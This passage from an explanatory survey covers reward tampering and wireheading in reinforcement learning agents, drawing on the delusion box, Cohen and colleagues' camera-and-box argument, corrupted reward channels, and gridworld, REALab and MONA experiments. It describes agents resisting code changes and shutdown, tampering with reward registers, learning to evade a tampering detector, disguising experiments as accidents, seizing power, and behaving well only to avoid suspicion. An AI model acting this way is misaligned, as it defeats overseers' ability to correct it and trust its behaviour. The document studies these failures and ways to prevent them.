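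For example, suppose Ana's assistant looks 100 steps ahead, and before each step there is a 1% chance that her firm will permanently replace its code. With the box set to 1, the assistant can expect a total reward of about 63. It can't get more than 1 per step, so it can raise the total only by keeping its code running longer. Cutting the risk to 0.1% per step would raise the expected total to about 95.

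Ring and Orseau's argument implies that an agent that had taken over its own reward could still be dangerous. Even if it had no further use for the world, it would have a reason to act against anyone who might change its code, including people trying to correct it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review related arguments that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to intervene in their own reward.

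However, Statement 6 depends on special assumptions. The agent's code can take only two forms, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The observation must also hold all the information from the inner environment, including the true reward, so that the agent loses nothing by falsifying its own. The result covers an optimal agent that already knows its environment.

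The most important assumption is that the simpleton's replacement code would not leave the box set to 1. If it did, the rewards would continue and the original agent would have no reason to prevent the change. An engineer could in principle use this by making the maximum reward continue after a shutdown, but an agent that expected this might try to cause the shutdown.

The other agents fit the pattern less well. The goal-seeking agent may need real information to stay safe, which conflicts with using the box to satisfy its goal. It might first find a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent faces a similar dilemma, because watching for danger exposes it to observations it can't predict. The knowledge-seeking agent needs its code to stay intact to keep learning, but its behaviour does not reduce to survival (Statement 7),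 since an agent that merely stays intact may learn nothing new.

### How strong are the arguments?

Ring and Orseau present most of their claims as "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous results. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also notes that the arguments about the box look formal but are not complete proofs. Later papers sometimes cite the claims less carefully. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, for instance, cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" as if it were an established property.

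The weakest step is the assumption that the agent will discover the box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough for *P*(DB) to be as high as the argument needs. Hibbard's paper restates this as a claim that exploration can bring the probability as close to 1 as we like. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some starting weights would also make AIXI keep to a fixed policy forever, even if a better one existed, as long as the fixed policy's reward was not too small.

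An agent that earns a fairly good reward from honest work might therefore never test the box. Ring and Orseau describe a similar case in their Statement 5, where the world deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became safe.

The agents are also far from anything people can build. Ring and Orseau do not assume that their agents are computable, because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. In the second half of the paper, an infinitely fast device outside the world runs the agent's code. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, which makes it difficult to put AIXI inside its own environment.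 Running the code outside the world avoids this difficulty. A real agent would have limited time to search for a box, and might fail to recognise one. But if an agent with unlimited intelligence would still choose the box, we can't expect greater intelligence alone to stop an agent from using it.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent avoids the delusion box, but by having no interest in what anyone wants. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes it as completely autonomous and needing no teacher. If Ana put such an agent in charge of her payments, it would look at the real accounts and have no lasting reason to falsify them, but it would pay a supplier only if that taught it more than leaving the bill unpaid. Hibbard objected that this objective is too specialised, and looked for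 a way to protect agents whose goals people had chosen.

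## Can an agent learn from the signal that the person is what matters?

A more useful agent than the knowledge-seeking one would use the rewards people give it to work out what they want, and then pursue that. Ana might hope that after enough key presses her assistant would realise they stand for her approval of well-kept accounts. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to decide instead that the signal itself is what matters.

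### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Their main thought experiment assumes away one of the hardest parts of the problem by imagining a magic box that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, and displays this as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect this number.

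Because the box is always right, nobody can blame a later failure on a badly chosen measure. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says this is why he dislikes the term "specification gaming". It suggests that people could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully.

Two hypotheses explain the rewards the agent has received so far. On the *distal* hypothesis (far from the agent's own computation), the reward equals the number the box displays. On the *proximal* hypothesis (close to the agent's computation), it equals the number in the camera's image. Other hypotheses also fit, at points between these two or beyond them. For example, the reward might equal whatever number travels down the wire after the program has read the digits. Ana's assistant could form a similar hypothesis for every link between the accounts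 and the register.

An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world, since nothing else changes the number on the box. Cohen grants that it might still seek power to make sure things go well. If the reward came from a person's report of their own satisfaction, seeking power might not increase it, because the person might not be satisfied with an AI that had taken over the world on their behalf.

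### What a card in front of the camera shows

Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident in the distal hypothesis and gives the proximal one the remaining 10%. On an ordinary day the box shows 0.6, the camera sees 0.6, and both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the distal hypothesis is

0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9.

The agent learns nothing from this observation, and wouldn't from ten thousand more like it. To learn more, it has to make the two numbers differ. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and his co-authors suggest that it could do this by putting a piece of paper between the box and the camera.

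| Experience | Box shows | Camera sees | Reward | Distal | Proximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 ordinary steps | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One step with a card reading "1" | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the equipment works perfectly, a single trial is enough to decide between the hypotheses. If each hypothesis allowed a 1% chance of the other result, the probability of the distal hypothesis would fall to about 8% after one trial and below 0.1% after two.

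The trial with the card showed the agent that the distal hypothesis was false about what determines the number it receives. If the agent's objective is to maximize that number, this is all it needs to know. An agent that wanted to find out what people meant by the number could explain the 1 by supposing either that people care about the box and the card fooled the camera, or that people care about what the camera sees. Both explanations predict the same reward, so the agent's probabilities would still be 0.9 and 0.1 after the trial.

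The paper's abstract makes a claim of this second kind. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". In a more cautious version of the abstract, Cohen and colleagues argue that "given a few assumptions" the agent will meet a "fundamental ambiguity" in the data about its goal.

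### Would an advanced agent run the test?

In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions:

1. To act competently beyond a certain level, an agent must form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person could.
2. A very advanced agent is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty and to understand the value of information.
3. The agent will not begin by regarding the distal hypothesis as far more plausible than the proximal one.
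4. The cost of an experiment to tell them apart is fairly small.
5. With a rich enough set of possible actions, it is probably possible to take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

To support the assumption about forming hypotheses, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use its early attempts to find out what scores points. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, he considers it a key insight that if people can think of a possible explanation for the rewards, a very advanced agent should think of it too. This argument is persuasive for agents that must keep discovering new goals, but less so for an agent with one familiar task, which might do well without any theory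 of its reward. Some researchers also object that trained systems need not pursue reward at all.

Cohen thinks rational planning is the default but that designers can avoid it. He has designed an idealised agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act in its place. This agent would be reluctant to try an unfamiliar experiment, even one with a high expected reward.

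A small calculation shows how the assumptions about plausibility and cost work together. Say that honest work earns 0.6 per step and that the trial uses up one step, in which the agent earns nothing. If the proximal hypothesis turns out to be true, the agent can leave a card reading "1" in place and earn 1 per step from then on. With 1,000 steps left, honest work earns 600. Running the trial first earns, on average,

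999 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 639.

The trial would still be worth running if the agent gave the proximal hypothesis only a 0.2% chance, so an agent with a long future can have reason to test the two hypotheses even when one seems far more plausible. With only six steps left, the agent would need to give the proximal hypothesis more than a 30% chance. In Cohen's more extreme example, an agent that cares only about its next five rewards should not test two hypotheses if one is a billion times likelier than the other.

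The figure of 639 also assumes that nobody minds the agent holding up a card. If people might permanently shut it down for doing so, the trial is worthwhile only when the chance of shutdown is below about 6%. Cohen thinks that a brilliant agent could usually find an experiment with little downside, and might be able to pass it off as an accident. An agent that understood cameras well might not need the experiment, since it could predict the result. The assumption about the downside of experiments would then matter less, but preventing experiments would also give little protection.

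### The chess program and the button

Cohen's own exception is a program that plays chess. Its distal hypothesis is that it gets reward for winning at chess. Its proximal hypothesis is that a computer on a planet called Earth is simulating a chess game, and that reward arrives when this computer records a win. The proximal hypothesis is far more complicated, and the program has almost no way to test it because all it can do is move pieces. Cohen expects a rational agent to spend no time on it.

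If the story about Earth took 100 more bits to write down, AIXI's weighting would divide that story's starting weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With the payoffs in the example above, a test would then be worth one step of work only if the agent had more than 10³⁰ steps ahead of it.

This protection weakens as agents become more useful. An agent that works in the world already has to understand computers and cameras, so it needs few extra bits to describe a reward that depends on one of these devices. Ana's assistant works with payment software every day, so it could easily consider that its reward comes from a memory cell.

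One of the interviewers suggested fixing this by having people hold up false cards themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some way of telling it, such as a button that marks a reward as false. The button's signal would also have to reach the agent's computer. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that the reward is what the camera sees *as long as nobody has pressed the button*. This hypothesis fits all the training data as well as the distal one does.

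The repair does make the proximal hypothesis more complicated. If the added clause took 5 bits, the hypothesis would keep 1/32 of its weight and fall from 10% to about 0.35%, which is still enough to justify a test with 1,000 steps left. A 10-bit clause would reduce it to about 0.01%, and a test would then be justified only if roughly 14,000 steps were left. Cohen thinks that many such measures together might make an agent ignore the proximal hypothesis, and wants researchers to find out. If the measures failed, the agent would have a new reason to keep people away from the button.

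Making an agent ignore a reasonable hypothesis may make it less capable. In the interview, Cohen discusses an agent that learns to collect a star that has always appeared on the right of the screen. If the agent becomes certain that its goal is to go right, it will fail as soon as the star appears on the left. He expects this kind of closed-mindedness to limit what an agent can do. The button repair requires the same closed-mindedness about one question, while leaving the agent open-minded about everything else.

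### From controlling the camera to guarding it

If an agent held a card in front of the camera, people could take the card away. Cohen and his co-authors expect an advanced agent to foresee this. Once it accepts the proximal hypothesis, its best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible, and anyone who might remove the card threatens that plan. The University of Oxford's summary gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and then might kill any real person who could take the photograph off.

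The same reasoning covers much less likely threats, such as the comet Cohen mentions in the interview. Suppose the agent could raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If a failure would mean losing all of that reward, the improvement is worth about 0.9 years of maximum reward. This is a tiny fraction of the total, but the agent gives up nothing it cares about by building a comet defence. The defence would use energy that people need to grow food, but the agent's objective doesn't account for that need. According to the article in The Conversation, the agent would want all the usable energy on Earth for a "fortress" around its camera, which would leave none for us to live on.

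Designers could try to penalize the agent for the energy it uses, although Cohen thinks it is unclear how to build this in. The penalty would also depend on a meter, which the agent could tamper with.

This conclusion depends on much stronger assumptions than the card trial did. The agent must care about the distant future, always place some value on extra security, and be able to take over the world. Cohen describes a design meant to rule out a takeover, in which the agent and a human operator are sealed in together and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the operator leaves. The agent can display text to the operator, but should have no way to affect anything outside in time to benefit. The length of an agent's horizon can itself be a weak point. An agent that cares only about the next hour might break the clock that times it, so designers should ask how long breaking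 the clock would take.

The assumption that a more capable agent would win is easier to accept when a single agent faces unaided humans. The interviewers asked whether other advanced AI systems could protect us. Cohen replied that if those systems also learned their goals from rewards, they would have the same flaw. A more capable agent could offer them maximum reward forever in return for staying out of the way, and they would have no reason to refuse. His reply would not apply to protective systems with a different design. Cohen and Hutter later argued in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction.

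Cohen doubts that a less capable agent would cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. People would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad, so an agent that planned for the long term would avoid doing so. This argument assumes that people would notice the tampering and respond firmly. If Ana's firm would only repair the damage afterwards, her assistant could justify tampering with the register even with a much lower chance of success. Agents that face mild consequences may therefore tamper long before they could take over anything.

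Good behaviour would also be weak evidence that an agent had accepted the distal hypothesis. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent could expect far more reward after a takeover than before one. It might therefore earn rewards honestly in the meantime only to avoid suspicion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the work by Cohen and colleagues as an analysis of the limiting case and cites it alongside research on designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

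### When the agent treats its reward as evidence

The discussion so far concerns an agent whose objective is a high approval score. An agent that instead uses the score as evidence of what people meant has no incentive to fool itself by tampering with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already studied whether such an agent could succeed in learning what they meant.

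In their model, each state of the world *s* has a true reward *r*(*s*), their name for the intended reward. The agent sees only

*r̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*r*(*s*)),

where the *corruption function* *C*ₛ describes what the channel does to the reward in that state. In most states it may do nothing. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. For the shower, *C*ₛ turns every true reward into a 1. The model covers deliberate tampering in the same way, as a set of states in which the observed reward differs from the true one.

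They measure an agent by its *regret*, which is how far its expected true reward falls below that of the best possible agent that knows which world it is in. The *worst-case regret* is the largest regret in any of the worlds the agent has to allow for.

Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and the agent has to allow for every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. The worst-case regret of any such agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent, for every starting state and every length of time.

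The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. For example, suppose the robot has ten steps to spend on baking cakes or standing in the shower, and it observes a reward of 1 for both. In one world, baking cakes is truly worth 1 and standing in the shower 0, and in the mirror world these values are swapped.

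The robot can't tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. If it bakes for seven steps, it earns 7 in the world where cakes are good and 3 in the other. Whatever it does, the two totals add up to 10, so in one of the worlds it earns 5 or less. An agent that knew the truth would earn 10 in either world, so the robot's worst-case regret is at least 5 out of a possible 10. No learning method could do better by this measure than tossing a coin at each step.

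Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because observed rewards have no dependable connection to true ones if any corruption at all is possible. The theorem shows that an agent can't learn the connection from the rewards alone, so someone has to supply an assumption about it.

Everitt and colleagues next assume that the agent can move freely between states and stay in any of them, that many states have high true rewards, and that only a few states are corrupt. They compare an ordinary agent, which maximizes observed reward, with one that maximizes expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. They prove that even under these reasonable assumptions, both agents do almost as badly as possible in some sets of worlds.

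For instance, imagine ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. An agent that thinks corruption is unlikely will explore them all and settle in the state that shows 1. But the observations also fit a world in which that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two of the ten states are corrupt in this world, yet the agent loses 0.9 per step for as long as it runs. This happens even if the agent is trying to maximize true reward, because it never receives any evidence against its choice.

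This is a worst-case result, and the second agent can do better. If its initial beliefs about corruption are accurate, it does as well on average as any agent with the same information could. But Ana would have to supply those beliefs, and she could not use the assistant's rewards to check them.

### What extra information would help?

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a corrupt state gives too high a reward, the agent therefore never gets feedback that contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues consider *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about the value of one state while it is in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether standing in the shower is a good use of its time.

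Suppose at most *q* states are corrupt and the agent can get from any state to any other. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward of every state, in a finite expected time, if it can observe each one in either of two ways:

- from at least one state that the designers have made safe from corruption; or
- from more than 2*q* different states.

If there is a safe state, the agent can believe what it observes there. Otherwise it can take a majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt and it asks about the shower from five states, at least three of the answers are correct and therefore agree. Under either condition, the average regret per step of an agent that seeks true reward provably falls to zero. Ordinary rewards meet these conditions only if there is no corruption.

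They think two sources of information look promising. An agent could learn human values from stories, which can describe almost any situation and which it can hear in many places. A supervisor could also evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in the laboratory, where the designers have checked the equipment.

The number of corrupt states makes this difficult to apply to an agent that can tamper. A state in this model is a configuration of the whole world, so if Ana's assistant edits the program that writes to the register, it corrupts every state in which the edit is still there. Asking five of Ana's colleagues instead of Ana doesn't help if all five look at the same falsified screen. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility result returns when the corruption is consistent everywhere, because the agent can't distinguish that case from one with no corruption.

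Watching people act, instead of receiving rewards from them, only partly avoids the problem. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent observes human behaviour and tries to infer the goal behind it. Cohen argues in the interview that distal and proximal hypotheses arise here too. The distal hypothesis is that people acted as they did because they wanted good results. But their actions also reliably caused a record of human behaviour to enter the agent's machine, so the agent could adopt the proximal hypothesis that this was their purpose, and seize the machine to keep such records coming. He thinks an agent might find this hypothesis less plausible than its equivalent for rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which an agent of this kind misreads a person's actions in one corrupt state and stays there forever. The example is more contrived than the shower example, and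 they suggest that such agents may be less vulnerable.

Human choices can also mislead an agent even when every sensor works. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The paper shows that a common method of learning rewards from choices can confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else.

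In their simplest model, a person passes through an unpleasant intermediate state, worth −1, to reach a goal worth, say, 20, and then has to wait a long time before trying again. If the wait averages 100 steps, repeating the cycle earns about 0.19 per step. Suppose the agent mistakenly values the intermediate state at +1. It will stay there permanently, because it calculates that staying earns 1 per step and the full cycle only about 0.21. The person gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. Much as in the camera example, the agent has settled on something that regularly came before what the person wanted, though here it has not tampered with anything.

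The agent may also be able to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly, so it has a reason to tell the user the password. The paper defines an "uninfluenceable" learning process, which the agent cannot manipulate and which works much like Bayesian updating. Such a process would remove the agent's reason to interfere with the evidence but would not ensure that the evidence was good enough, because an agent can update its beliefs correctly and still settle on the wrong one of the ten states.

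If better information isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent less determined to find the best option. A *quantilising* agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the highest. When *q* of |*S*| states may be corrupt, a well-chosen threshold keeps the average regret per step to at most

1 − (1 − √(*q*/|*S*|))².

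With one corrupt state in a thousand, this is about 0.06, whereas the agents that looked for the best state could lose almost 1. The result relies on many states being good, few being corrupt, and the agent being able to stay in the state it picks. The guarantee can be much weaker in more realistic settings, where an agent has to keep moving between states to collect its rewards.

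## What have experiments with simulated sensors and reward registers found?

The arguments so far mostly concern ideal agents. Since 2017, researchers have also trained small learning agents in simulated worlds where the agents could tamper with their own feedback. The experimenters know both the reward an agent received and the reward it should have received, so they can measure the difference directly.

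### The tomatoes and the bucket

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small test worlds. Each has a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a hidden "performance function", which measures what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their squares. At each step, every watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent gets reward for each plant that looks watered. Another square holds a bucket. An agent that steps there sees every plant as watered, as if it had put the bucket over its head, although the plants haven't changed.

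The bucket is like a delusion box that occupies one square, except that the agent has to walk to it and can't water anything while it stays there. Suppose an agent ignores the bucket and waters each plant every 20 steps. About 76% of the plants will be wet at any moment, but to an agent standing at the bucket, all of them look wet. The agent therefore gets the highest observed reward by going to the bucket and staying there for the rest of the episode, which lasts up to 100 steps.

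Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, which each use a small neural network and learn by trial and error. Each had 20 training runs of a million steps, and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. Both agents learned to collect a high observed reward by using the bucket, and as a result scored poorly on the hidden performance function. Getting them to maximize the observed reward at all had taken a good deal of tuning.

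Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the test is unfair because the agent never sees the performance function. They ask how the agent could know that the bucket square isn't a clever solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler. They reply that designers will often specify rewards badly, and that we want agents to follow the spirit of an objective. Still, the agent can't learn the difference from its rewards, since a sprinkler and a bucket would produce the same ones, just as baking cakes and standing in the shower did for the household robot. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the task with language models, which may already know what a bucket over the head does.

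### Rewards stored in blocks

The bucket works because the programmers wrote a special rule for its square. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) wanted tampering to arise from the ordinary physics of a simulated world instead.

Most reinforcement learning experiments rely on the *secure feedback assumption*, that the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward. This holds automatically in a normal simulator, because the program that computes the reward passes it straight to the learning algorithm and nothing inside the simulated world can change it. A simulated version of Ana's assistant could wreck every machine in the office without affecting how the reward reaches the learning algorithm.

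In REALab, a platform for three-dimensional simulations, all feedback reaches the agent through *registers*, physical objects that the agent can push, carry or throw. A register usually consists of two blocks, and the number it stores is the distance between them along one axis. To record a reward of 3, the feedback program puts the second block 3 units from where the first one originally stood. If the agent nudges the second block, the number is wrong only until the program next writes to the register. If the agent drags the first block back by 5 units, every later reading is 5 too high. Kumar and colleagues compare the first case to distorting one report of a person's preferences, and the second to changing the preferences themselves.

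The researchers use the true reward only to evaluate the agent. They also compare each number the program writes to the register with the number the agent reads. A difference means that something disturbed the register, but it doesn't show whether the agent was exploiting it or bumped into it by accident, so the researchers need a baseline.

In the main task, the agent moves around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

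Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved:

- An ordinary reward learner ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them to new places. Moving a block changed the observed reward by far more than an apple did.
- An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and left the registers alone.
- An agent that received advice on the value of each action, and chose the best-rated action one step at a time, collected apples until its route took it close to a register. It then picked the register up.

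### Asking about one action and taking another

The agent that took advice had a reason to use a register it could already reach, but not to seek one out. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to remove that reason too in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

In their setting, a supervisor rates actions and takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. An ordinary approval learner receives a rating of the action it has just taken. If that action moved the register, the inflated rating counts in the action's favour. *Decoupled approval* breaks this connection. At each step:

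1. The agent draws an action at random from its current policy, which gives each action a probability, and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action, the *query*, from the same policy.
3. The supervisor rates the query, and the rating passes through the register, which the first action may have disturbed.
4. The learning algorithm uses the observed rating to make the query more or less likely in future.

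A two-action example from the paper shows why this works. In Ana's office, the assistant could either pay a supplier, which she rates 1, or move the register, which she rates 0. Moving the register adds 10 to any rating that passes through it.

| | Assistant pays a supplier | Assistant moves the register |
|---|---|---|
| Ana rates paying a supplier | 1 | 11 |
| Ana rates moving the register | 0 | 10 |

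An ordinary approval learner gets a rating only for the action it takes. That rating is 1 when it pays and 10 when it moves the register, so it learns to move the register. A decoupled learner can get a rating for either action, whichever one it takes, so its ratings cover all four combinations. The assistant then learns to pay, because tampering raises both ratings equally and paying is always rated one point higher than moving the register. If it moves the register half the time, for example, the average ratings are 6 for paying and 5 for moving the register.

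The general argument is short. In one version of the algorithm, each update changes the policy in proportion to the observed rating times ∇log π(*k*), the direction that makes the query *k* more likely. If the true rating is δ(*k*) and tampering adds *c*, the average update is

*E*[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = *E*[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + *E*[*c*] · *E*[∇log π(*k*)].

The last term splits into two factors because the agent draws the query independently of the action that causes *c*. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. The average update is therefore the same as with an untouched register.

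Another version, which uses Q-learning to estimate each action's value, needs an extra correction. When the estimates favour tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. Over a training run, the inflated ratings therefore fall mostly on queries about tampering, even though the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently at each step. Uesato and colleagues fixed this by making smaller updates for actions that the agent asks about often. They ran the two-action example 100 times with different starting estimates. The corrected algorithm favoured the honest action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs for the uncorrected one and none for the ordinary approval learner.

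### Which corruptions does the guarantee cover?

The proofs cover *additive, query-independent* corruption, meaning that the agent observes *d* + *c*ₛ. Here *d* is the true rating, and *c*ₛ is an amount that can depend on the state of the world but not on the query. For example, a button might add 10 points to every rating.

Suppose Ana's assistant can overwrite the register so that it shows 1 regardless of her rating, and does so on half of its steps. Queries about paying a supplier always return 1, and queries about tampering return 0.5 on average. The honest action still scores higher, but by half as much as before. If the register is stuck at 1, the assistant can't learn anything from Ana's ratings. Decoupling may therefore still help when overwrites are rare and temporary, but not once they are permanent.

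The proofs also exclude what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the rating only for queries about themselves. If the assistant persuaded Ana that moving the register was good practice, she would rate that action more highly and leave her other ratings unchanged. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect the method could tolerate such actions if they were rare enough.

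The supervisor also has to be accurate. This may be harder with decoupling, because Ana would have to rate actions the assistant never took, without seeing their results.

### How did decoupled approval compare with other learners?

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on the apple task. The ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and the ratings did not discourage tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampered if the register was ever wrong by more than 10.

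| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval learner (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval learner (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward learner with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

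The learner with the secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate must be accidental and serves as the baseline. The better decoupled learner tampered no more often than that. Most learners had two training runs. The ordinary reward learner had three, and its tampering rate varied by about 20% across them, perhaps because its inflated rewards made training unstable.

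Replacing reward with one-step approval produced most of the improvement, cutting tampering from 78% to 26% or 18% before any decoupling. In a second task the supervising network penalised tampering, and all the approval learners tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. But in 1,000 randomly generated tasks where corruption could outweigh the true ratings, the decoupled learner reached at least 80% of the supervisor's score in every task, while the ordinary approval learner did so in 35%. So decoupling seems to matter most when chances to tamper lie along the agent's normal route and the supervisor doesn't recognise them.

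The detector was another neural network, which penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode if it was more than 50% confident. It caught all tampering by an ordinary reward learner trained without it. An agent trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

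### The camera and the two boxes

Decoupling deals with tampering that is rewarded immediately, while Farquhar and colleagues studied plans that take several steps to earn a reward. Their 2025 camera task is based on an example Stuart Armstrong published ten years earlier. On a four-by-four board, the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, up to a limit of 50 steps.

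The agent can leave one box in the camera's line of sight, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first. A run that leaves the camera unblocked earns slightly less than 1 point, while a run that blocks it earns at least 1.5, even if it takes all 50 steps. The designers' hidden measure subtracts a point for the second box, so blocking the camera achieves nothing by that measure.

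Blocking the camera earns no points at the time, so it benefits the agent only if the agent gets credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues' short-horizon method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), instead relies on an overseer to consider later consequences. In this experiment, the approval for a move measured how good the resulting position was for someone who would then do the task as intended. Moving a box in front of the camera therefore earned approval only if the move happened to make getting a single box into the hole easier.

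The researchers used an exact planning method to show that a one-step agent leaves the camera alone. They found the same pattern when they trained neural networks, with ten runs for each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives the final rates from the published data: the MONA agent did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases, and the ordinary agent in 7.7%.

The MONA agents might never have tried blocking the camera. To check whether this explained the result, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a network that already blocked it every time. The network unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task. The test had only three runs, but it suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

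### What did the short horizon cost?

With perfect approval, the short horizon did not reduce performance on the intended task, but the researchers had computed that approval from a complete solution. When they added random errors to it, one-step agents did the task less reliably, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without any blocking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

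A designer would therefore have to find a horizon long enough for the task but too short for tampering. In a variant with partly transparent boxes, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. Outside a test world, nobody knows in advance the minimum number of steps needed to tamper, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

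Even with better tuning, an agent trained this way won't learn a good strategy if its overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, both because of this limitation and because they thought reward hacking in those systems could still be detected and fixed.

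An overseer could try to avoid this drawback by rating each action only after seeing its results. But this would restore the incentive that the short horizon removed, since the agent could again earn approval by setting up a later trick. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in a separate task with a language model.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a real designer would have. One classifier estimates the chance that a move leads to the intended behaviour, another estimates the chance that it leads to tampering, and the approval is the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained on this signal never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent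 that rarely accomplishes anything has little chance to tamper, so we can't yet tell whether learned approval would stop a competent agent from tampering.

### How much do such small worlds tell us?

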